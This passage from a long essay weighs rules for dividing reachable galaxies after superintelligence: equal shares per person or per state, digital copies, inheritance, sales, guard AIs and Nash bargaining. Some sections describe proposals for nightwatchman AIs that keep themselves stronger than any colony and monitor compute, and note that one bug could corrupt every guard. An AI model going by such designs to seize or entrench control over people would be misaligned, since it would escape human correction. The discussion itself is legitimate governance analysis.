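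Equity comes closer to a share of everything, because shareholders have a claim on whatever the company later acquires. If OpenAI ended up owning a billion galaxies, someone with a ten-billionth of its stock would have a tenth of a galaxy. If a rival acquired those galaxies instead, that person might have nothing. Giving everyone an equal stake in every AI company would solve this problem, but governments would probably create funds only for their own citizens. An American fund that made every American rich would do nothing for people in countries without a leading AI company.

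### One share per person or one per state

Giving every country an equal share can produce extreme inequality between people. If the 193 members of the United Nations received equal shares, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get as much as India, with about 1.45 billion. The table compares equal shares per country with equal shares per person, using 20 billion galaxies and 8 billion people.

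| Rule | Tuvalu's galaxies | Galaxies per Tuvaluan | India's galaxies | Galaxies per Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share per person | 25,000 | 2.5 | 3.6 billion | 2.5 |
| One share per state | 104 million | 10,400 | 104 million | 0.07 |

If every state got an equal share, a Tuvaluan would get 145,000 times as much as an Indian, and every 14 Indians would share one galaxy. This is hard to justify morally. Few people think that being born in a small country makes a person's life worth more, or that a family is entitled to less whenever its neighbours have children.

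Countries would also have an incentive to split. If each of India's 28 states became independent, the United Nations would have 220 members, and Indians would have 28 of 220 shares instead of one of 193, which is about 25 times as much. Equal shares for religions or moral views would cause the same problem, since people could create new ones, and someone would have to decide which were genuine.

A share that goes to a state may never reach its people. A dictator could keep all 104 million galaxies, leaving citizens no better off than if their country had received nothing. Giving shares to individuals is safer, but only if the AI or some other authority outside the country protects those shares. Otherwise, a government that can confiscate people's houses could probably confiscate their shares too.

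Still, there are reasons to consider groups. A rule that treats states as equals may be easier to negotiate, because governments are the ones who sign treaties. A small nation like Tuvalu might also worry about its culture if a neighbour has 145,000 times as many galaxies, but 25,000 galaxies are enough to preserve a culture of 10,000 people many times over. Tuvalu would be too weak to resist an attack, and firm protection for every owner would help more than another 100 million galaxies.

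*AI 2040* gives every person an equal share even though states have a very unequal say in the agreement. The United States and China negotiate it, while other countries join as what Astral Codex Ten describes as observers who don't quite have a vote. People in those countries still get the same tickets as Americans and Chinese. A group that doesn't represent everyone equally can therefore write an equal-share rule, although people without a vote have less assurance that the rule will last.

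### Why the shares should be equal

One argument for equal shares is that no one made the stars or has done any work on them, so no one seems to deserve more of them than anyone else. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 reflects part of this idea by barring states from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as their territory.

The argument is much weaker for resources that people have made. Data centres, power stations and AI companies exist because somebody built and paid for them, and their owners can say they took risks to do so. *AI 2040* and Miller's proposal avoid this dispute by dividing only resources in space, whereas Leake and Guthmann would divide existing compute or capital too. Leaving existing property alone would barely reduce the amount to be shared, since nearly all the resources are in space. But the owners of the first factories and rockets could have a large head start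 in reaching those resources, and the builders of superintelligence may claim a reward for making them accessible.

If nobody has earned the galaxies, nobody can claim a larger share on merit, but it doesn't follow that everyone should own the same number. People could instead hold them in common, give more to those who need more, or reserve most of them for future generations.

Alexander thinks voters may tolerate great fortunes less once AI does all the work. A reader of *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* suspects the same, partly because many people now oppose redistribution in the hope of becoming rich, and would change their minds once that was impossible. The post itself, however, predicts that massive redistribution will remain politically unacceptable. If so, that is a reason to favour rules for unclaimed resources, which don't require anyone to give up what they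 already own.

Another argument is that a company that builds superintelligence endangers people who never agreed to it and don't own its shares. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) calls this a risk externality and argues that everyone exposed to it should get some share of the benefits as compensation.

Fair compensation might be very small by cosmic standards. Someone with 40 years left to live who faces a 10% chance of dying in the transition loses four years on average. An extra four and a half years if things go well would make up for this, because 90% of 44.5 is slightly more than 40. Even a thousand times that, 4,500 years, would use a negligible part of one star. The amounts would differ between people, since a 20-year-old has more to lose than a 90-year-old, and a dying patient may gain from the gamble.

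So the risk argument supports giving everyone something, but not giving everyone the same amount. AI companies haven't offered the public a veto over the gamble. If people had one, the argument would support equal shares more strongly, because each person could hold out for better terms and would have little reason to accept less than anyone else.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also think that society should satisfy a wide range of wants whenever this takes only a minute fraction of its resources. They call such wants resource-satiable. Shulman's million watts for each of 8 billion people comes to about one part in 5 × 10³⁰ of the starlight in the reachable universe. Someone who controlled nearly all of that starlight could make everybody else extremely rich by giving up a tiny share of it.

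This is an excellent argument for a generous minimum, but it makes equality seem less important. In the future that Guthmann wants to avoid, 10,000 people control 90% of everything. If everyone else divided the remaining tenth equally, each would have a quarter of a galaxy instead of two and a half. People with logarithmic utility would lose 3.3 doublings out of about 111, or 3% of their expected gain, while people with linear preferences would lose 90% of theirs.

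The better reason to want more than a minimum is that a minimum may not protect people from those who own far more. In a comment on *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, one reader argues that "property is power", and that very unequal holdings tend to grow more unequal because the rich use what they have to take more. They might do this by paying for laws that favour them, or by force. On this view, a society can prevent extreme inequality only while people are equal enough to act together against it. Someone with a quarter of a galaxy could live comfortably, but could lose it if the owner of a million galaxies wanted it. An enforcer that nobody could bribe or defeat would reduce this danger, so the argument is strongest where enforcement is weak.

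Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also want the transition to avoid concentrating or reshuffling wealth far more than the present social contract allows. Guthmann's takeover of all capital would reshuffle wealth enormously. Equal shares of space would leave people's houses and savings alone, though today's billionaires would own hardly more of the universe than anyone else until trading began.

Equal shares may also be the easiest rule to agree on. Two strangers who find a banknote together will probably split it in half, because neither can give the other a good reason to accept less. Any unequal division among 8 billion people would require someone to justify the differences, such as why a nurse should get 1.2 shares and a soldier 0.9. An equal division avoids this and requires hardly any information beyond a list of names.

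Agreeing early on equal shares could make the transition safer. According to *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, the supplement on space that accompanies *AI 2040* warns against letting people expect a division based on bargaining power, because they would then spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce its risks. A credible promise of equal shares would remove much of the reward for getting ahead. The post doubts that *AI 2040* achieves this, because people who expect to be able to buy galaxies later still have a reason to get rich first.

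However, other obvious rules are almost as simple as an equal share per person, such as one share per state or letting everyone keep what they have. Each group will probably find its own favourite the most natural, and a group that could take most of the universe without help may see no need to agree on anything. The equal-share rule is also less familiar than it sounds, and people can't settle on a rule they have never heard anyone propose. *AI 2040* left galaxies out of its main text, Astral Codex Ten reports, because of worries that policymakers in Washington would find the subject too strange.

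These arguments make a good case for giving everyone a substantial share and a weaker case for making the shares exactly equal. The case for equality is strongest where resources are unclaimed, no other formula has wide support, and large owners could threaten small ones.

### Cruel and dogmatic owners

An equal division gives galaxies to everyone, including people who would use them badly. UmamiCuboid, a commenter on *AI 2040*, objects that large parts of the universe would go to religious fundamentalists, secular fanatics, and people who want new forms of life to worship them. They mention that about a quarter of the world is Muslim, but a religion's membership is a poor measure of fanaticism, because most believers of any faith don't want to dominate or hurt anyone. The objection doesn't depend on that figure, since if even a few per cent of people would misuse their shares, those people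 would together receive hundreds of millions of galaxies.

Owners could misuse their shares by being cruel or wasteful. One star like the Sun could power computation equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁵ human brains, while only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. If minds on computers can suffer, a cruel owner with one star could cause more suffering than there has been in all of human history.

A defender of *AI 2040* replied that the scenario prohibits slavery and torture, and that its rules could include a right to leave. Such prohibitions would have to work almost perfectly. If one in a million of 8 billion people wanted to torture minds on a large scale, those 8,000 people would together own about 20,000 galaxies. A ban that stopped 99.9% of them would still leave eight people with about 20 galaxies. Enforcement across galaxies would also be difficult. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every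 probe* (2026) notes that the inhabitants of nearby galaxies might take millions of years to learn that an aggressor had conquered one of their neighbours.

The prohibitions need definitions too. The space supplement to *AI 2040* acknowledges that an advanced superintelligence might need to think hard about exactly what counts as torture or slavery. For example, it would have to know which experiences are bad for the mind that has them. A commenter asked why people shouldn't then let superintelligence answer all the other important moral questions before they negotiate a treaty about space. One of the scenario's authors agreed that this would basically be the right approach, and said the scenario described particular rules to make the story concrete. On this view, equal tickets are an example of what people might choose after much better advice, but they might choose something else.

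Waste is harder to prohibit, because an owner who fills a galaxy with monuments, or with people who all repeat the same prayers, may not violate anyone's rights. UmamiCuboid considers the loss of what could have been there "incredibly significant". Someone who wants as much happiness as possible would count an empty galaxy as the loss of a galaxy's worth of good lives, even though nobody suffers in it.

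The defender mainly answered that the alternatives are worse. If people don't agree to leave one another alone, they will fight over whose values should rule everywhere, and whoever wins may be no better than the fanatics. Europeans once fought wars over religion in which each side believed the other's victory would be terrible. Agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than most other arrangements.

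If 30% of people would waste whatever they received, equal shares would waste about 30% of the universe. Giving everything to one randomly chosen person would carry a 30% chance of wasting all of it, which is the same loss on average but with far more risk. A struggle for control is therefore better than equal shares only if it favours people who would use the universe well. There is little reason to expect this, since ruthlessness helps people win such struggles more often than kindness does.

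UmamiCuboid isn't convinced that tolerance always does better, and cites the withdrawal of American forces from Afghanistan, which was terrible for the country's women. The example shows how much harm a policy of leaving others alone can permit, and it counts against any version of equal shares that treats each owner's territory as entirely their own business. It is a weaker criticism of *AI 2040*, whose rules would presumably forbid much of what the Taliban does, if someone enforced them.

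The two sides also disagree about how long dogmatism would last. The defender would be surprised if settlers kept the same doctrine for more than a few thousand years, and thinks that over a billion years even strict believers would probably create something beautiful. In the same discussion, Wei Dai asks what would stop people from telling their AIs to keep them faithful. Some believers would surely do this, and others might copy them to prove their devotion. Past doctrines changed partly because children rebelled and teachers made mistakes, and a sufficiently capable AI could prevent both.

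The defender accepted that some of this would happen but expected it to affect only a small part of the universe. Wei Dai's worry seems the stronger of the two, because it requires only an obedient AI and a believer who asks. One possible remedy is a rule that people can't make permanent commitments without some understanding of what they are giving up. It would help adults about to commit themselves, but it is less clear how it would protect children whose parents had already done so.

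UmamiCuboid would prefer to let an aligned superintelligence decide, but admits that this is less politically feasible. People now alive might consent only if they were promised a large part of the universe for themselves, though UmamiCuboid would be surprised if they insisted on all of it. This suggests a compromise that divides one part equally among everyone and lets the AI use the rest for whatever it finds best. If the part divided equally were a tenth of the total, each of 8 billion people would still have a quarter of a galaxy. Bad owners would then control a tenth as much as under a full division, but everyone would have to trust the AI's judgement about the other nine tenths.

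## Who gets a share later, and whether shares stay equal

Shares that start equal may not stay equal, because people have children and give away, sell or steal property. A society that can run minds on computers could add new people far faster than any earlier society, so the 8 billion who received the first shares might soon be a small minority. Whether shares stay roughly equal depends on what newcomers get, what owners may sell, and who protects shares that are millions of light years from the nearest court.

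### One person's ten billion copies

Suppose one person lives as a mind on a computer and makes a copy, then both make copies, and so on. At one doubling a month, there would be 17.2 billion of them after 34 months. Energy wouldn't necessarily stop this growth. If each mind ran on 20 watts, as a human brain does, 17.2 billion of them would need about 340 billion watts, or 3% of what humanity uses today. A person limited to a million watts, Shulman's equal share of the Earth's energy, would have to stop after 15 doublings, but an equal share of the Sun's output would allow 51.

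*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) compares copying digital minds to having a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. If people had such machines, governments would probably limit births soon, since a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system.

The most obvious way to treat newcomers as equals is to give every new mind a full share by taking a little from each existing owner. With 17.2 billion copies and 8 billion other people, the copies would own 68% of everything, and each of the others would go from 2.5 galaxies to 0.8. Ten more doublings would leave the others with about a thousandth of a galaxy each. Copying would become a legal way to take other people's property, and anyone who wanted to avoid losing theirs would have to copy themselves too. If everybody did so at the same rate, no one's family would gain and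 every mind would end up with less.

A much smaller guarantee has the same weakness. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe, which is between a million and 100 million stars. Providing this for 8 billion people would take only eight millionths of the total. But a quadrillion minds with that share would use up everything, and a single person's copies would pass that number at the 50th doubling. Bostrom and Shulman accept that a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction almost from the start, whereas human births would take much longer to cause the problem.

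Splitting one share among all of a person's copies removes the incentive. The 17.2 billion copies would together own the two and a half galaxies that the original received, and nobody else would lose anything. Each copy would still have at least seven stars. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar rule for elections, in which people who duplicate themselves share one vote with their duplicates. There is a decent moral case for splitting the share when the copies are exact, because each remembers deciding to make copies and knowing that they would have to split it. New copies also resemble each other far more than a woman of 60 resembles herself at 20.

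Deciding what counts as a copy is difficult. Someone could edit each duplicate slightly, or create new minds from scratch who agree with their maker about everything. A commenter raised this problem under the July 2026 reply to *AI 2040*'s epilogue, and added that people might do it secretly. The reply's author answered that the law could treat clones as one entity, and that forcing newly created minds to share their maker's views could violate the scenario's universal rights. This answer works for clones but is less convincing for other new minds, because ordinary parents also shape what their children believe, and a court would have to distinguish upbringing from engineering.

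Leake's rule avoids that question by making the original share all a family will ever get. Whoever creates a new person, whether a copy or a child, has to provide for them out of that share. Even a cosmic share yields only enough power for 2.5 × 10³⁵ brains, which would cover 117 doublings. A family that doubled every year would outgrow it in little more than a century, long before anybody could reach most of the galaxies.

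| Rule | All the copies together | Each copy | Each other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full share for each new mind | 68% of everything | 0.8 galaxies | 0.8 galaxies |
| One share split among a person's copies | 2.5 galaxies | At least 7 stars | 2.5 galaxies |
| A fixed share that parents divide | Up to 2.5 galaxies | Whatever the parent gives, possibly nothing | 2.5 galaxies |

The main objection to leaving a child's share to the parents is that the child might get nothing. The child never agreed to those terms, and a parent who has spent everything on monuments can't support anyone. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their child's needs, or that a government might set a quota on births. A bond seems better. If the bond were one star per child, a person with 125 billion stars could still have an enormous family, and no child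 would start with nothing.

### Digital minds with claims of their own

Copies of people are one kind of digital mind. Companies may also create AIs that want things for themselves, and some of these may be conscious. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or chips and however they came to exist. Anyone who accepts this will struggle to defend a rule that gives two and a half galaxies to each human and nothing to an AI with a very similar mind. Equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, though. Bostrom and Shulman think a state might, for example, restrict the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making more.

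Equal payments could also be disastrous for humans, because digital minds will probably cost much less to keep alive. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If a state divided a basic income equally among a rapidly growing population, each payment would fall below what a human needs to survive and approach what a digital mind needs. Dividing the money according to how much good it does would be no better for humans, since it might mean paying for a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's.

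Some digital minds could also gain more from compute if engineers designed them to enjoy intense pleasure without getting bored, or to want things that are very easy to provide. Shulman and Bostrom call a mind that turns resources into wellbeing with superhuman efficiency a *super-beneficiary*. A simple utilitarian would transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful to them.

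Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. Utilitarians would get 99.99% of what they want. Humans would get about 2 million galaxies, or one for every 4,000 people. Compared with an equal share of everything, a person with logarithmic utility would lose 13 of about 111 doublings of resources and keep 88% of the expected gain. This is close to Shulman and Bostrom's guess of 90% or more. A person with linear preferences would lose almost everything. Shulman and Bostrom also consider a more generous reserve, in which the humans alive at the start control perhaps 10% of everything. They think it very plausible that more than 1% of humanity's allocation should go to past generations, for instance by carrying out the wishes of the dead.

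A bigger worry is whether humans could keep even 0.01% once digital minds outnumbered them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. This might well work, but it resembles genetically engineering children to respect their grandparents' property, which many people would find sinister even if the children grew up happy.

Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, hopes that self-interest would be enough to make AIs respect human property. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, he argues that AIs with lasting desires should be free to earn wages and own property. Humans might eventually do no useful work and live off their investments. On this view, AIs would still respect human property for roughly the same reason that 49 American states don't vote to seize everything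 in Alaska. If they did, every other state would wonder whether it was next. An AI that expected newer models to make it obsolete would have a similar reason not to set a precedent for the powerful taking property from those who are no longer useful.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could distinguish between those who produce something and those who don't. Assadi replied that every AI might one day be among those who don't. That fear depends on AIs continuing to become obsolete, so it would disappear if AI progress stopped or if engineers could always upgrade old AIs to keep up with new ones. A superintelligence that reliably enforced everyone's shares wouldn't need to rely on this fear, so Assadi's argument is most useful as a backup in case enforcement is weaker than planned.

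### The great-grandchildren of the colonists

The forum writer Jacob Cannell compares Leake's rule to the American colonists of 1700 dividing all future wealth among themselves. Some families would have had few children or left everything to the eldest son, and would have grown steadily richer. Others would have had many children and divided their estates until each heir got little. Cannell thinks something close to this happened in parts of the American South.

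Inheritance could make equal shares very unequal within ten generations, even if nobody cheats, works harder or makes a bad investment. Suppose everyone starts with one share. In some families every couple has one child, who inherits both parents' shares, while in others every couple has four children, who each inherit half a share. If people marry only within their own kind of family, then after ten generations each person in the one-child families has 1,024 shares and each person in the four-child families has 1/1,024 of a share, a ratio of about a million to one.

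Cannell also asks why people alive today should get to divide everything. Leake answers that they control which new people come into existence. Cannell doubts that most of them will have this control, because the few who create the AI will have nearly all of it. Even if Leake is right that people alive today have this control, that doesn't show they are entitled to divide everything among themselves. The colonists of 1700 had some control over who was born in 1750, but few people now would think this entitled them to own everything their descendants might need.

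Cannell predicts that an AI aligned to humanity as a whole probably wouldn't let the first generation live forever off its original holdings. Most people, Cannell thinks, would prefer a society that taxes permanent wealth and uses the proceeds to endow newcomers. (Cannell also objects to equal shares because they don't reward the people who built the AI, which is a separate argument.)

How well such a tax works depends on how fast the population grows. If total compute is fixed and the population grows by 1% a year, an annual tax of about 1% on everyone's holdings provides a full share for each newcomer, and shares stay equal indefinitely. If the population doubles every year, the tax has to be 50%, and after ten years each original owner has about a thousandth of what they started with. So taxation can replace the parents' contribution when the population grows slowly, but a society with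 unrestricted copying would need birth limits as well.

The tax could also encourage waste. Owners who lose 1% of their unused energy every year have a reason to use it sooner, even though Ord's calculation suggests that waiting for the universe to cool might yield vastly more computation. The state could reduce this problem by collecting the tax in galaxies and leaving them untouched until somebody needed them.

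Cannell gives no evidence about what most people would prefer. Inheritance taxes are unpopular in many countries, which counts against the prediction. But people may view taxes on wealth differently when the rich never die. Fortunes now pass to someone younger every few decades, and without death or taxes they might never change hands.

### Whether people should be able to sell

Sales could make shares unequal much faster than births could. *AI 2040* lets people sell their lottery tickets and winnings, and in its epilogue those who were rich before superintelligence buy up other people's galaxies. The scenario's main text, AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, presents the effects of its recommended treaty as predictions, so this concentration of ownership is presumably a prediction of what free trade would lead to, though the epilogue treats it as tolerable.

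The July 2026 reply disagrees strongly, because it regards a galaxy as a supply of years of life. It compares the epilogue to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet Union collapsed, when ordinary people received shares in state companies. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of what the state had owned. The reply would make shares *inalienable*, meaning that owners couldn't sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. The law already makes some things inalienable. Americans can't sign over their Social Security benefits, people in most countries can't sell their organs, and no one can sell themselves into slavery.

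UmamiCuboid doubts that most people would be able to sell, because giving everyone a ticket would flood the market and there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. But suppose the richest 1% own half of all wealth and spend all of it on tickets. If everyone else sold, each seller would get about half the mean wealth per person. That is several times what a typical person owns today, so many poor people might accept it. They would have less reason to sell in *AI 2040*, where the citizen's dividend would already have made them rich, unlike Russians in the 1990s, who had no such income.

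UmamiCuboid's point makes a universal underclass less likely, but a small group could still become overwhelmingly rich even if most people keep their shares. If a tenth of the population sold theirs to the world's 3,000 or so billionaires, each billionaire would gain about 670,000 galaxies, or more than 250,000 times an equal share.

A complete ban on transfers has drawbacks too. It would stop people who want to live near Earth from swapping a distant galaxy for a nearby star, and people with different values from making trades that benefit both. According to the reply, this drawback is acceptable, and almost everyone would probably find some use for a galaxy, even if they only mined it and sent the output home. A ban would also prevent parents from endowing their children, and Leake's rule is based on those endowments. An exception for children would be easy to abuse, since a poor person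 could create a "child" whose only wish was to serve a rich buyer.

A partial ban might be better. The law could make one star per person inalienable and allow people to trade the rest. Everyone would then keep enough energy for an extremely long life, so nobody would die early because they had sold too much. Rich owners could still acquire enough to threaten everyone else, so the partial ban depends on strong enforcement. Where enforcement is weak, the case for a complete ban is much stronger. *AI 2040*'s space supplement suggests a milder rule, a waiting period before people can sell, and calls even that somewhat paternalistic. A delay would help people who sell because they don't understand what they own, but not those who know its value and need the money.

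### Holding most of it back

Equality might last longer if most of the universe were left unallocated at the start. The July 2026 reply suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light years now and letting a later competition or civic process assign each further shell of 1,000 light years. The space supplement similarly suggests handing out a tenth of everything immediately, another tenth after a hundred years, another after a thousand, and so on.

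These schedules differ greatly in practice. A sphere with a radius of 1,000 light years is about one part in 4.5 × 10²¹ of the reachable universe, so nearly everything would remain open. A tenth of the total is 2 billion galaxies, far more than anyone could reach within a century. The shell-based schedule follows what people can use and leaves much more time to notice mistakes.

A comment on Forethought's essay about guarding space proposes raising everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what happens and then doing it again. The commenter counts about nine steps before people have their full share of the collectors around the Sun. Raising each person's energy from today's 1,500 watts to an equal share of the Sun's output would take 13 or 14 steps. Either way, people would learn how owners behave with ten or a thousand times today's resources before anyone received a star, let alone a galaxy.

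Releasing compute in stages doesn't settle who should get a share. If an AI divided each batch equally among everyone alive at the time, people would have a strong reason to make copies of themselves just before the date. If it counted only the original 8 billion, newcomers would get nothing from any batch. If people competed for shares instead, those who used their first share to make themselves cleverer would tend to win the next competition. The reply acknowledges this and suggests that some adjustment between rounds might keep the later ones fair. That seems possible, but past winners would put pressure on the people designing the adjustment.

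### Markets and elections instead of a final settlement

Goldstein and Salib trust markets and elections to correct a bad first division, and they cite American industry as a historical example. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Resources tend to pass to whoever can use them best, an owner who holds out for a higher price encourages others to invent substitutes, and a government can break up a company that becomes too powerful.

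They also oppose equal shares. In their view, very fragmented ownership makes resources expensive to use, because a developer has to bargain with many owners, any of whom may hold out for more. They think clear, medium-sized bundles of property usually work best, even if the first people to arrive keep what they take.

This is a good argument against giving each person a few stars in every galaxy. It has little force against giving people whole galaxies or whole stars, because someone who owns two and a half galaxies has ample resources and can use them without anyone's permission. Goldstein and Salib also predict that AI will make bargaining much easier, and if they are right, fragmented ownership will matter less.

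The comparison with oil and steel also fits poorly. Standard Oil lost its position partly because others found new oil fields and new industries emerged. Once someone owns every reachable galaxy, there are no new sources of energy to find, and nothing can substitute for energy in general. Better technology will still get more from the same energy, so an owner might trade galaxies for inventions. But a superintelligence may discover most of the useful inventions early, leaving newcomers little to sell.

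The economic theorems that Goldstein and Salib rely on give no reason to prefer one initial distribution over another. Under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach an efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. A world in which one person owns every galaxy can be efficient in this sense. The theorems also imply that a society can reach any efficient outcome by choosing the right initial distribution and then letting people trade. That is a reason to combine markets with equal shares.

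Their case for elections is stronger. Voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, because they can remove a government when things are plainly going badly. If equal shares led to extreme inequality after a century, voters could introduce a tax like Cannell's, whereas a permanent settlement would leave them no remedy. Goldstein and Salib argue that this ability to correct errors matters more when the future is harder to predict and when rulers who live for thousands of years could entrench bad policies.

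Goldstein and Salib recognise, however, that if every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most compute could copy AIs to create the most voters and buy the election. They suggest denying votes to AIs that merely follow one person's instructions, and capping the total vote of AIs with goals of their own. Governments might also limit how fast AIs reproduce, or require some random variation in the political views of new ones. Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules in a constitution so that a temporary majority couldn't remove them.

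Even a perfectly democratic government can only tax people it can reach. An order to a galaxy 100 million light years away takes at least 100 million years to arrive, and a reply takes as long to come back.

### A guard in every star system

Kevin Kohler, cited by Forethought, remarks that old empires held together when messages took up to about three months. A court in another galaxy would learn of a crime millions of years late, and the neighbours might prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than punish it. If defence is easier than attack in space, most owners could keep their galaxies without help. But defenders couldn't stop a neighbour from torturing minds inside its own borders, or stop a weapon that destroyed everything around it at the speed of light, if physics allows one. Damon Binder puts the chance that anyone could ever deliberately trigger such destruction at about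 25%.

Forethought therefore wants every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a *nightwatchman*, an AI limited to enforcing a few basic rules. After arrival, the nightwatchman would keep itself stronger than anything else in the colony, which might require it to inspect large factories and any new superintelligence. It would let new probes leave only if they also carried a nightwatchman. It would also stop owners from burning up stars in a race to claim more territory, and audit how they used their compute to prevent torture and the construction of weapons that could destroy other star systems.

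People could also use the nightwatchmen for other purposes. Two owners too far apart to check on each other could ask their local nightwatchmen to enforce a contract, and a government could have the nightwatchmen collect taxes. When voters added a new prohibition, or scientists discovered a new way to destroy the universe, someone would send all the nightwatchmen an update. The expansion of space would eventually carry the most distant colonies out of contact, so they would stop receiving updates.

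If a fast self-replicating probe left without a guard, a guard sent later might never catch up. A slow probe that can't copy itself is harmless. Forethought favors delaying settlement until people have thought carefully about the rules. Even a delay of 10,000 years would put only about two millionths of the universe out of reach.

Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a guard that would start work much earlier, on Earth, around the time the first superintelligence appears. Neyman imagines it as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. It would stop invasions, large bioterror attacks and the construction of rival superintelligences. If Russia were preparing to invade Poland, for example, the guard would warn Russia that the attack would fail and, if necessary, destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. *AI 2040* includes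 something similar. In Astral Codex Ten's description, humans still decide ordinary policy after about 2040, while aligned AIs control the nuclear weapons and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

Neyman's guard would also block premature claims to space. If England had signed a treaty in 1700 that traded the Milky Way beyond Earth for Canada, nobody today would think it binding, because the signatories didn't speak for future people and had no idea what they were giving away. Buying galaxies today might be no more legitimate. On this view, people shouldn't sell their space tickets, or perhaps even receive them, until they understand much better what the tickets are worth.

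The major powers could amend or retire Neyman's guard by consensus. A commenter pointed out that negotiations today take place with war as a last resort. A guard that bans war changes what each party would get if talks failed (its disagreement point). On Earth, that could be existing property without war, but space has no equivalent, so the powers might have to settle some of the hardest questions before turning the guard on.

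Another forum comment suggests a less forceful way to influence how people use their compute. Large superintelligences would host many private, mostly independent portions of compute. A host would charge tenants less for computations it valued and more for those it disliked, and unhappy tenants could move to another host. A host that disliked a galaxy full of identical prayers, for example, could make it expensive to run instead of banning it. But if the host charged a believer twice as much as a scientist, equal budgets would buy the believer half as much compute. Tenants would also need several hosts to choose from, and moving between galaxies could take millions of years, so most might be stuck with the nearest host.

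### What the guards would cost

Forethought admits that putting a nightwatchman on every probe would lock in a code of law. A code that covered too much or was too hard to change could prevent moral progress for billions of years, while criminals would find ways around one that covered too little, or rewrite one that was too easy to change. A network of unbeatable guards would also be the kind of single dominant institution, able to lock things in, that Goldstein and Salib doubt will ever emerge. It would protect whatever pattern of ownership it was instructed to, including the ownership of galaxies that poor people had sold too cheaply.

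Neyman expects much less lock-in, because the guard would mainly keep the peace and leave the division of the universe to people with better advice. This is plausible, though a guard that decides when claims to space become valid will strongly affect who gets to make them. Also, if changing the guard required consensus among the major powers, a country that benefited from the existing rules could block reform forever.

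If all the guards were identical, one bug could disable or corrupt every one of them, and each would be the strongest force in its star system. Using several designs reduces that danger but makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. If each of ten designs has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is nearly 10%. Variety is clearly safer if a rogue system can harm only itself, but it may be worse if one can destroy everything around it. Either way, the guards would have to be extraordinarily reliable, because with 10²¹ stars in reach, a failure rate of one in a trillion would still leave a billion systems unguarded.

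The guards would also have to watch people closely. They might have to monitor every large industrial facility to stop anyone from building superweapons, and they would have to look inside computers to prevent torture there. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that reads everything on a private machine, reports only whether it found a crime and then erases its memory of the rest. Its code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. The inspector would protect secrets from other people, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to being watched at all.

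Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once settlers had filled the reachable universe and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Most lives might come after that point, so only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance. But the minds in a cruel owner's galaxy would have no protection after the guards switched off. Forethought also says it would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code.

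## Bargaining between factions

The guards in these plans would enforce whatever division of compute their builders had agreed on. If nobody were strong enough to dictate that division, the strongest factions would probably have to negotiate it. A *faction* is any group that bargains as one party, such as a state, a company or a political movement.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, introduced the model that economists usually start from. A bargaining problem consists of every outcome the parties could agree on, together with what each would get if they agreed on nothing, which is their *disagreement point*. Nash assumes that both parties are highly rational, bargain equally well and know exactly what the other wants. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. If an agreement is worth *u*₁ to one party and *u*₂ to the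 other, and having no deal is worth *d*₁ and *d*₂, they choose the agreement with the highest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

among those that leave neither of them worse off than having no deal.

Nash showed that multiplying the gains is the only rule that meets four fairly weak conditions. The parties never settle for one outcome when another would be better for both. If their positions are exactly alike, they gain equally. Removing an option they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice. Finally, the units for measuring satisfaction make no difference, so nobody can get more by scoring their wishes out of 1,000 instead of out of 10.

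The proof uses units in which the agreement with the highest product gives each party a gain of 1. No other agreement can then give them a total gain of more than 2. If one did, the parties could draw lots between it and the first agreement, and with the right odds the lottery would have a product above 1. All the real options therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the total gain never exceeds 2. Parties in equal positions gain equally, and parties who waste nothing reach the full 2, so from this set they would choose a gain of 1 each. Removing the added options doesn't change that choice.

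### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two factions with linear preferences can either share 100 units of compute or fight over them. Fighting destroys 20 units, and the stronger faction wins the other 80 with probability 0.7. It therefore expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 units from a fight, and the weaker faction expects 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the stronger faction gets *x* units in a deal, it gains *x* − 56 and the weaker one gains (100 − *x*) − 24, or 76 − *x*. The product (*x* − 56)(76 − *x*) is largest halfway between 56 and 76, so the Nash division is 66 to 34. Each faction gets its disagreement point plus half of the 20 units they save by not fighting.

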